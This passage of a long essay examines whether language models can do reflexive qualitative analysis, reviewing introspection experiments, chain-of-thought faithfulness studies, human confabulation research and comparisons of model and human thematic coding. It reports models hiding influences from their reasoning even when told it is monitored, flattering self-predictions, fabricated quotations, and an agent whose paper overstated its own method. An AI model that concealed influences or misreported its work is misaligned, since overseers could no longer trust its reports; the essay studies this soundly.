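In the functional sense, the proof is strong evidence that Claude can keep track of mathematical relations through very long arguments. It is less clear how much of the insight was Claude's rather than Alpöge's. Turing's oral examination would help. A number theorist could ask Claude which steps would fail under a weaker assumption, or why an earlier approach had not worked, and check the answers.

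It is also hard to generalise from the proof to the analysis of interviews, because the results are checked differently. Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so a system can try an enormous number of steps and keep those that pass. No program can check the label on the remark about the mother in this way. A person has to judge whether the label misses what the speaker lacked, and other people may disagree.

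## Whether a model can examine and report its own states

To check a model's claim that the interviewer's question suggested its label, a researcher needs to know what happened inside the network when it produced the label. Noticing what influenced an interpretation is the component of reflexivity that experimenters can measure most directly, because they can change what happens inside a network, which they can't do with a sociologist, and see whether the model's report changes too.

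A model that reported its influences accurately would still lack much of what reflexive researchers want. It might describe its internal states correctly but fail to identify what it meant to a golfer that his interviewer took the bus. It would also still have to revise its codes. People can do some reflexive work by examining a document, without observing their own minds. For example, a researcher might reread her codes and find that she has called every borrower irresponsible.

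### What counts as an introspective report

An introspective report is a system's statement about its own internal state that is accurate and caused by that state. Many experimenters also require the system to have some access to the state that an outside observer lacks, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You can know you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, but other people have to watch what you do or ask you.

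Models often say things about themselves that fail one of these conditions. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one. That description was inaccurate, because one pathway in the network had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that it may say this only because it was trained to, without inspecting itself.

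A report can also be accurate without privileged access. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own temperature setting. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that such judgements followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, and that a different model judged the setting just as well after reading the same sentence.

Lindsey also requires that a report come from an internal representation of the state it describes, which is harder to test. If an experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin with the natural phrase "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" because that word is now the most probable. The report is accurate and the stimulation caused it, but nothing in the network represented a thought about love before the word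 came out. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought, since a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes".

### Concept injection

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested Claude models by adding a known concept to the network's internal numbers and asking whether the model detected it. He calls this procedure concept injection.

1. The experimenter asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records the numbers in one layer just before it answers.
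2. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average from the numbers for "bread". The difference, *v*, stands for whatever is specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. He asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, a program replaces the numbers *h* in that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the injection.
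5. Another model grades the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

The order matters because a model that had already started writing about bread could work out from its own text that something was wrong. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. Without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never falsely reported one in 100 trials. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The models did not say yes more often, so the injections were not simply making them more likely to answer yes to any question.

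In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model wrote that there was no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept affected the answer, but the model did not report it. Stronger injections often made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an analyst's task because it tests whether a model recognises an output as its own. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, for example "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" into the model's processing of the earlier sentence, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the answer did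 not have this effect. The model's reply apparently depended on its earlier internal state, as introspection requires, and this led it to say it had intended a word that Lindsey had written.

Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He used only a few prompts, and nothing like an injection happens in ordinary training or use. He could verify that a model had detected an injection and named it, but he couldn't verify its descriptions of how the thought felt. He also didn't show directly that models represent their own states, and he thinks several narrow mechanisms could explain the results.

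### What the models notice

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude, so they have repeated them on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. In the best layer, Qwen reported an injection 54 per cent of the time, but it never named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

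Even the detection needs careful controls. At some layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At settings where it did better on questions about itself, it still said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so it seems to have some specific ability to detect them, but less than the raw rate would imply.

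Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injected thought from other oddities. In one condition they injected nothing, but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues add that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large. Such a program would detect many injections without representing its own states in any interesting sense.

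*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that is more complicated than a single threshold. Shortly after the injection, some features that respond to many kinds of disturbance suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely different parts of the network, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered the internal numbers while keeping the visible text fixed, and interpreted its results as a functional kind of self-monitoring. Whether to call either mechanism introspection depends partly on how much a representation of one's own state has to contain.

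For interview analysis, it matters more whether a report identifies the right influence than whether it detects that there was one. An analyst who says that some assumption has affected her codes, but guesses wrongly which one, has given little help in revising them. Detection may also fail for other kinds of state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), from November, injected a "pain" state that changed how models behaved, and the models could learn to name it without error. But when asked about it, they reported it almost no more often than in matched controls, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points.

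### Latent introspection

A model may also have information about its state without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the concept and asked the model whether there had been an injection. Because they had fixed the earlier text in advance, it held no clue to the answer. The model could detect the injection only from traces left in the numbers it had stored for that text.

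By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could retrieve information about its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 per cent, while the rate of false alarms rose only to 0.8 per cent.

They also converted the numbers in each layer into probabilities for words, as if the network had stopped there. Around layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent after an injection in some conditions, and the last few layers then pushed it down. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests a reason. Training models to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When its researchers removed Gemma's internal direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8 to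 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

The explanatory document might have just made the model easier to sway, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked control questions. Injections hardly changed the model's answers to easy factual questions, but they changed answers it was unsure of, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers changed more than the answers about injection. The researchers got better evidence by asking the model which of nine concepts they had injected. With the most favourable prompt, its internal numbers indicated the right concept almost every time for "programming" and 89 per cent of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread", a pattern that random confusion would not produce.

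The effect of prompting is hard to predict. A vaguely worded question followed by meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. A researcher who asks a model whether her wording influenced its codes therefore learns very little from a no, and not obviously more from a yes if the prompt explained at length how such influence works.

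### Whether models know themselves better than others do

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to its own states. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and trained a second model to predict the first from the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, so it seemed to be using information that the records did not contain.

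As Singh and colleagues note, the model might have done this by simulating its answer. A person can often predict whether she would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it, without examining her sense of humour. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling. The result also depended on training, and similar experiments do not always reproduce it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would change their answers. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own.

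Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge of language, an area where one might expect to find it. A model assigns every sentence a probability, so a researcher can check whether "the keys are here" gets a higher probability than "the keys is here". She can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. If models introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage in the 21 open models they tested. The models often answered well, but their answers apparently came from general knowledge of grammar rather than from access to their own probabilities.

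Blandfort and Pawar extended the question to behaviour that matters to users in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). They measured how often 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and compared these predictions with predictions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

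| What the models saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models made better predictions when they saw the test questions, but they had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. On some tests the models behaved so similarly that there was little specific to each one to predict. On others they differed a great deal, but their predictions still missed how. Asking about "you" consistently made the predictions more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

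Some evidence points the other way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Another model then had to predict what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, both with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

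NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent removes a fifth of the errors, so the score is 0.2. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger.

The tasks differ enough to explain much of the conflict. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast rates of behaviour, often embarrassing behaviour, whereas Mayne and colleagues asked for the reasons behind one decision. Explaining a code is more like the second task, which is encouraging for anyone who wants models to do it. But a model could explain its decision better than an outsider without examining how it made that decision, because the same network produces both the decision and the explanation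 and tends to rely on the same considerations in each.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every model that used them. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

### Whether reasoning traces admit their influences

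An explanation of a decision is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. Researchers have more to check when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In a common test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours another answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

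In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the kind of training predicted them better than model size did. These figures are rough, because different ways of classifying the same traces gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the final answers. A researcher who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

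Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested models in a setting closer to research work than a quiz with artificial hints. They asked 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, about contested matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The models also received information about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or from a tool. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails or notes.

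When an answer followed the user's preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. Every model recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool instead of a message, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often.

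Many researchers who use AI now let it read their project files. If the parenting researcher's notes show that she expects to find trauma everywhere, a model that reads them may code her data to fit that expectation without mentioning it. She would be more likely to find out if she had stated her expectation in the prompt, which is when she least needs the warning. These tests are limited because they check whether the reasoning mentions an influence, and a model could mention one that made no difference.

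### An argument from evidence

In *From bullshit to friction*, Ahluwalia, Wilde and colleagues (2026) use unfaithful explanations to argue that language models are incapable of genuine reflexive analysis. They also say that models produce "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech indifferent to truth. They conclude that models "cannot be shown to engage in the necessary internal work of meaning-making" or to establish relationships with the people being studied.

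1. Reflexive analysis requires internal work, in which the analyst examines how she arrived at her interpretation.
2. The obvious evidence that a model does this work is its own account of its analysis.
3. Such accounts are often unfaithful, and models produce them without regard to whether they are true.
4. So nobody can show that a model does the work.

This argument depends on how models behave, so better evidence could overturn it, unlike the claim that only humans make meaning. If next year's models named the real influences on their codes 99 per cent of the time, the third step would be false. For now, the argument also gives researchers a reason for caution that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of reflexivity.

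However, this does not establish that a model is unable to examine its interpretations. Failing to show that it does so is different from showing that it doesn't, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a model whose network carried information that contradicted its answers. The second step is also doubtful, because a researcher can change a suspected influence and check whether the codes change and whether the model's account changes accordingly, as Lindsey did with injected concepts. The claim should therefore be "has not been shown" rather than "cannot be shown", at least for the kind of work an analyst does.

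Calling a model's output bullshit, on the grounds that the model is indifferent to truth, adds little to this. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but people rely on it because its readings depend on the temperature. They can likewise rely on a model's account of its codes only to the extent that the account depends on what produced them. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations carry some information about how the models decide, but far too little to justify trusting any single explanation.

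### People confabulate too

The argument would also apply to people if their explanations were unfaithful. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that they often are. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for a reason, nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone said no.

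In another study, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mother used it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely filling a gap in one's knowledge with a plausible but false account.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. The explanations and guesses were much alike, and when people were right about an influence, observers usually were too. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely with general theories about what makes people act. Blandfort and Pawar found nearly the same of language models, which describe themselves with a theory of AI assistants. Lindsey's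 experiment with the word "bread" also has a human counterpart. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and when they missed one, they often gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

These studies leave room for some self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and denied only that they observe the processes that lead to their judgements. A shopper may know that she was comparing the knit of the stockings and be wrong only about why the last pair seemed better. Ceron-Anaya reached his conclusion about the golfer by noticing how another man's answers changed, not by observing his own mental processes.

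Still, the findings create a problem for Ahluwalia and colleagues' argument. If frequent confabulation means that nobody can show that a model is reflexive, the same seems to apply to a researcher whose only evidence is her own account of why she chose a theme. Defenders of human reflexivity therefore need other evidence for it.

### Reflexivity as a practice

They can reply that reflexivity is repeated work over time, not a single act of looking inward. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers answered on the spot about a choice that meant nothing to them, whereas a qualitative researcher keeps a diary for months, returns to her transcripts after writing a first draft, and explains her themes to colleagues who disagree. *DeTAILS* (2025), a study of a program that helps people do thematic analysis with a language model, calls this iterative and self-critical work central to the reflexive method. But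 the program's users spent most of their time reworking initial codes instead of returning to their themes, and they often questioned the AI rather than their own assumptions.

This is a good reply, because other people and later readings can catch what introspection misses. Acquaviva did not have to work out alone how not having a B12 deficiency affected her analysis, since Clarke had one and could tell her what she was overlooking. The researcher who resents her brother may never learn why she is hard on borrowers, but a colleague can point to the labels that show she is. The case for human reflexivity would be stronger with evidence that researchers who keep diaries and argue with colleagues get better at identifying what influenced their codes, since confident people can also spend a year elaborating the same mistake.

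But the reply also weakens the case against models. If researchers can be reflexive despite confabulating, because they check their interpretations against the data and with other people, then unfaithful explanations don't by themselves rule out reflexivity in a model. A model can keep notes in a file, reread the transcripts a week later and revise its codes when someone objects. Researchers could test whether it revises the right ones without relying on its description of its own motives.

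Being answerable to others is harder to reproduce. A supervisor can ask a student in March to defend a theme that she wrote in October. The student may misremember how she arrived at it, but her name is on the thesis, and she may have to tell the people she interviewed that she got them wrong. A model could read its October notes and produce a defence, perhaps a better one. But the company that made it may have replaced it by March, and if the defence fails, the student still has to answer for the theme.

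## Tests of language models on qualitative analysis

Most experiments on self-report use artificial tasks, such as an injected concept or a quiz question with a hint. Other researchers have had models analyze real interviews and compared the results with human analyses of the same material. Tanisha Jowsey, the open letter's lead author, and De Paoli, one of its sharpest critics, have each run such a comparison, using some of the same data, and got nearly opposite results.

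### The Copilot study

In their "Frankenstein" study of September 2025, Jowsey and colleagues asked whether Microsoft's Copilot could produce a reliable thematic analysis. They found five health studies whose researchers had published both a thematic analysis and its data before 2022, so the original analysts were unlikely to have used AI. The five included the study of parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder, one of a health programme for Indian teenagers, and one of older workers in health care.

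In September 2024 they uploaded each whole dataset to Copilot with a single prompt. They asked it to familiarise itself with the data, code it, develop and name four to eight themes, count the participants behind each theme, support the themes with quotations, and document the process, all within 800 words. They ran the prompt three times per dataset and assessed the first answer. Copilot took one to about two minutes.

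The researchers then searched the data for every quotation, both whole and in runs of three words. They called a quotation "modified" if some words had changed but the message had not, and "fabricated" if they could find nothing like it. These are the average percentages across the five studies:

| Quotations | Published articles | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.1 | 36.0 |
| Modified | 6.2 | 6.5 |
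| Fabricated | 14.8 | 57.5 |

Copilot's rate of fabricated quotations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points. All 14 of its quotations from the study of older workers were correct, but only 8 of the 44 from the other four datasets were. The fabrication rate for the published articles is probably too high, because the team that studied older workers had released only 15 of its 54 transcripts and nobody could check quotations from the rest.

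Copilot also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of data, although some datasets were over 150 pages long. It never reported how many participants supported a theme. Jowsey and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend that version of Copilot for thematic analysis, which seems right. In *Correction* (November 2025), Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues replaced two supporting tables and a figure but did not mention any change to the main results.

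Jowsey and colleagues' other conclusions are less secure. They report minimal overlap between Copilot's themes and the published ones. But two of the five published analyses were discursive, meaning they examined how social and cultural context shapes what people say, and the prompt did not ask for this. In the Indian study, where both analyses were ordinary thematic ones, three of the five themes were similar. They also write that generative AI can identify only descriptive codes and themes. But their prompt asked for "key recurring ideas" and suggested "pattern detection algorithms", so a student who followed it would probably have produced topic summaries too.

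The study provides little evidence about reflexivity. Jowsey and colleagues judged rigour partly by COREQ, a checklist that includes what researchers report about themselves and their reflexive practices. Copilot did not explain how it reached its themes, even though it was prompted to. That is a real failure, but nobody asked Copilot to state an assumption, look for its effects or reconsider a code. COREQ is also an odd standard because Braun and Clarke think such checklists push researchers towards small-q methods, as Jowsey and colleagues acknowledge.

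### De Paoli's re-run

De Paoli, who considers the letter's argument metaphysical, blames the bad results on the design of the experiment. He compares uploading more than 20 interviews in one prompt to putting 20 people in a one-seater go-kart. In December 2025 he reanalysed the parenting dataset, which covers 12 parents and 21 practitioners, with GPT-4o and a procedure from his earlier work:

1. The model coded one interview at a time and attached a quotation to each code. This produced 273 codes.
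2. It compared the lists of codes from pairs of interviews, merged duplicates, and repeated this until it had a single list of 84.
3. It grouped these codes into sub-themes, and then grouped the sub-themes into themes.

He also analysed the two groups of participants separately. Copilot had produced no themes about practitioners, whereas this run produced six.

De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotations and traced all of them to the data, although the model had condensed four. In one of these, a practitioner complained that a therapy programme never had "any childcare or school holidays or whatever", broke off, and then said that they needed to be able to provide it. The model joined the beginning to the end without marking the gap. De Paoli compares this to the way researchers tighten quotations for publication. Under Jowsey and colleagues' definitions, the four would probably count as modified,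 which would leave 17 of the 21 correct (81 per cent), about the average for the published articles. If he chose the quotations at random, a sample this small could contain no fabrications even if the overall fabrication rate were as high as 13 per cent.

Even so, De Paoli's result is far better than Copilot's on the same dataset, where Copilot fabricated seven of eight quotations. Language models therefore do not inevitably invent quotations when given interviews. The comparison does not show which change made the difference, because De Paoli used a different model, less text per request, separate steps and better-tested prompts all at once. An experimenter could find out by running both procedures on both models.

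Ordinary software can now catch invented quotations. Sadki (2026), in *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that the Geneva Learning Foundation uses to analyse what health workers write in its courses. In July 2026 a script compared every quotation in two finished reports with the original text, character by character, and blocked publication because it could not match 17 of them. The script had misread the formatting of 14. In the other three, the model had corrected a space or reworded a phrase to read more smoothly. This is the foundation's account of its own system, but the check is simple enough for others to copy. Accurate quotations are therefore a minimum requirement for an analysis, and are very little evidence of how well the analyst interpreted them.

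The themes in De Paoli's re-run are harder to assess because he matched them with the published ones himself, using the labels and some of the descriptions. He was fairly generous, pairing the published theme "lack of insight" with the model's "Professional Support Challenges", for instance. Two published themes, about the impact of trauma and about connection through shared understanding, had no counterpart in the separate analyses, although a sub-theme about trauma appeared when he combined the groups. Most of the model's themes, such as "Support Systems and Community", are topic summaries by Braun and Clarke's test.

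De Paoli doubts that the system did better than the original researchers, and says he is studying a hybrid of person and model. The person decided to separate parents from practitioners, chose roughly how many sub-themes to have, and judged whether the results were good enough. A signatory could fairly say these were the decisions that required an analyst.

### An agent that chose its own method

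In another experiment, a researcher left nearly all such decisions to an AI agent that could create and edit its own files. He gave it 48 interviews about loneliness with Londoners aged 18 to 24 from four deprived boroughs, and told it to choose a method of thematic analysis, carry it out and write a paper. He later asked it to meet the review criteria and to write a longer version, but he did not guide its interpretation.

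The agent wrote a memo on each interview, kept a codebook, and maintained a file that linked its claims to evidence for and against them. According to its paper, it changed its mind several times. It first treated home as protection against loneliness, but later interviews led it to distinguish being at home with people who understand you from being at home alone with your thoughts. One participant found friends more judgemental than acquaintances such as a hairdresser. The agent concluded that what relieves loneliness is having someone safe to talk to, even if that person isn't close. This theme is better than "friends and family", and it would have been hard to write before seeing the interviews.

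The researcher then compared the paper with the agent's files. The paper described a systematic search for cases that contradicted its claims, but the files suggested that the agent had checked only a selection. The agent's journal was also less complete than it had claimed. Some quotations were slightly wrong, and one came from a different interview. The paper also wrongly reported 16 participants in each of the four boroughs, which would make 64. The researcher thought these errors did not undermine the main findings. He could detect the overstated account of the method because the agent had left files behind. Other experiments would lead one to expect this kind of unfaithful self-description.

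It is also unclear how much of the interpretation came from the transcripts, because the agent had searched the literature first and its paper cites the original researchers' article on the same interviews.

### Comparisons published in 2026

Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's analysis of interviews with that of a researcher who had used the reflexive method. They had interviewed 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. The researcher, who had expertise in disability, analysed the interviews using Braun and Clarke's six phases. The model then went through the same phases one at a time.

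The two analyses used different names for their themes, so Markelius and colleagues measured whether they put the same remarks together. Their measure was

AMI = (*MI* − *E*) / (*H* − *E*),

where *MI* is how much knowing a remark's theme in one analysis reduces uncertainty about its theme in the other, *E* is how much it would do so by chance, and *H* is the uncertainty about a remark's theme in whichever analysis has more of it. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. The themes scored 0.231, well above chance but far from a match. The model scattered the remarks that the researcher had put under "power dynamics" across three of its themes. But only one person analysed the interviews, so there is no way to know whether two reflexive researchers would have agreed with each other any more than this.

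Markelius and colleagues also looked closely at six remarks. One student worried that robots might have hidden biases "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases", and the model coded it as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". The model's code leaves out "ableism", the word that connected the remark to disability. The researcher's code leaves out sexism and racism, but she kept "ableism" because she was studying disabled students. Her choice is a good example of what Big Q researchers mean by using a standpoint as a resource.

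The other examples are less convincing. One student found the robot so lifelike that they took time to develop a question, and the robot then stopped them from continuing. The human code was "Lifelike", while the model wrote "Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking". Markelius and colleagues gave the model's code a low rating because it extracts one detail instead of interpreting the whole remark. Many readers would think the model's code came closer to the point of the story than the human code. The lead author was the only rater, knew which codes the model had written, and did not rate the human codes by the same criteria.

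Perez and colleagues tested older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Nova Pro, on survey comments about work. In their Inductive Conceptual Rating, people first analyse the data, and the concepts they find become the standard. A summary loses marks for leaving out one of these concepts or adding another. For example, a summary with three of the standard's four concepts and one extra scores 3/5, or 0.6. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.76, and the human summaries between 0.86 and 1. However, the human summaries apparently came from the same analysis as the standard. A model would also have lost marks for including a real concept that the people had overlooked.

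A blind comparison avoids this problem. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five models apply a list of 72 codes to 2,560 messages from teachers using an AI platform. They measured agreement on each message as the number of codes both coders used divided by the number either used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. Agreement with human coders is usually treated as a measure of quality, and by that measure the models coded worse.

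An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them. When one coding was a person's and the other a model's, the researcher preferred the person's 51.5 per cent of the time and the model's 48.5 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The differences between models were larger. Liu and colleagues' ranking implies that the researcher would prefer Claude Opus 4.8 to the best human coder about 52 per cent of the time, but would prefer GPT-4o, the model in De Paoli's re-run, to that coder only about 31 per cent of the time.

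People did much better than the models with some codes that depended on a purpose the teacher had not stated, such as adjusting support to pupils at different levels. For that code, the judge endorsed 86 per cent of the disputed human uses and 27 per cent of the models'. The models had mostly seen the purpose where the judge did not, which is closer to inventing motives than to missing them. With other codes, the judge sided with the models even though the people had agreed fairly well with one another. For planning an entire lesson, the judge endorsed 32 per cent of the disputed human uses and 56 per cent of the models'. The figures for single codes are rough because they typically rest on about 18 disputed pairs, and another judge might have decided differently.

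*Agreement Is Not Quality* concerns small-q work with a fixed list of codes. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) comes somewhat closer to reflexivity, because experts rated the written justifications for codes as well as the codes. They rated a model's codes about as highly as those of three human annotators, and its justifications higher than those of all three. Such justifications help a reader see how a code might follow from a passage, but experiments on self-explanation give reason to doubt that a convincing justification describes what actually produced the code.

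### Why agreement cannot settle the dispute

*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies from 2024 and 2025 and found that researchers commonly assessed AI by comparing its codes or themes with those of human analysts. The review reports agreement above 80 per cent for descriptive themes and about 30 per cent for culturally nuanced ones, though the lower figure comes from one study of Japanese interviews. The review's summary of performance on reflexive thematic analysis relies on two studies, which used ChatGPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, both weak by current standards.

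Reflexive researchers don't aim for agreement. Jowsey and colleagues write that several social scientists may find different things significant in the same data, and they quote Heraclitus on how no one can step into the same river twice. By that standard, differing from the published themes shouldn't count against Copilot.

A high agreement score does not refute the letter, because two analysts can agree almost perfectly by sorting remarks into topics, and the signatories accept that software can do similar work.

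A low agreement score doesn't confirm the letter's claim either. Suppose that a model and Victoria Clarke analyse the survey of people with pernicious anaemia and agree on very little. The model may have misread the responses, read them from another defensible standpoint, or noticed something that Clarke missed. The score would be the same in each case, so someone would have to go back to the responses to find out which had happened. A low score is more informative if people agree closely with each other and only the model differs, because the difference then needs an explanation. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, but their judge still preferred the models' codings nearly half the time.

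One problem with asking experts for a verdict is that the result depends on what they rate. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT-4 scored higher than people on credibility and consistency but lower on depth. Someone who cares mostly about consistency would prefer the model, but a Big Q researcher would not. Answering De Paoli's question of whether the results are "close enough to that of a human analyst" also requires specifying in what respect they should be close.

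### A test to agree on in advance

A better test would measure differences that both sides care about, without using the word "reflexive" in the measures. Both sides would have to write down their predictions before seeing any results. A signatory who thinks a model by definition cannot be reflexive could then take part without giving up that view, since she presumably also expects a model's analysis to be worse in ways readers could notice.

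The test might go as follows.

1. Researchers conduct about thirty new interviews with people who agree to let both humans and models analyse them. Afterwards, each participant privately notes which of their remarks mattered most to them, and why. The organisers keep these notes sealed.
2. Several researchers and a model see only the research question and the interview guide, and list the themes they expect. This makes it possible to count how many themes somebody could have written beforehand.
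3. Eight experienced reflexive researchers and eight separate runs of a model analyse the transcripts. The signatories choose the researchers and the critics write the model's instructions. The researchers may keep diaries and consult colleagues, and the model may keep files and reread the data, but nobody steers it.
4. Every analyst hands in themes, the passages under each theme, and a list of assumptions with the passages that depend on them. A program checks the quotations.
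5. Each analyst then receives two objections to assumptions on the list. The transcripts support one of these objections and not the other, in the opinion of a panel that includes people from both sides. The analyst can revise the codes or defend them.
6. Judges from both sides read the analyses in a common format, with the transcripts at hand and without knowing who wrote what. They also guess whether each analyst was human, which is a check on whether the format really hid it.

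Judging by their published views, the signatories might predict the following.

| Measure | Prediction about the model |
|---|---|
| Share of themes that somebody had listed beforehand | Higher than for the researchers |
| Remarks important to participants whose significance the analysis misses | More, especially when the participant did not explain it |
| Interpretations that the transcripts do not support | More |
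| Response to objections | Changes the wrong codes, or gives in to the bad objection |

Scoring the response to objections requires two numbers. Suppose the panel decides that ten passages depend on an assumption that the good objection defeats. If an analyst changes eight codes, six of them in those ten passages, she has found 60 per cent of the passages that needed changing, and 75 per cent of her changes were needed. A model that recoded all 200 passages in the dataset in response to the objection would find all ten, but only 5 per cent of its changes would be needed.

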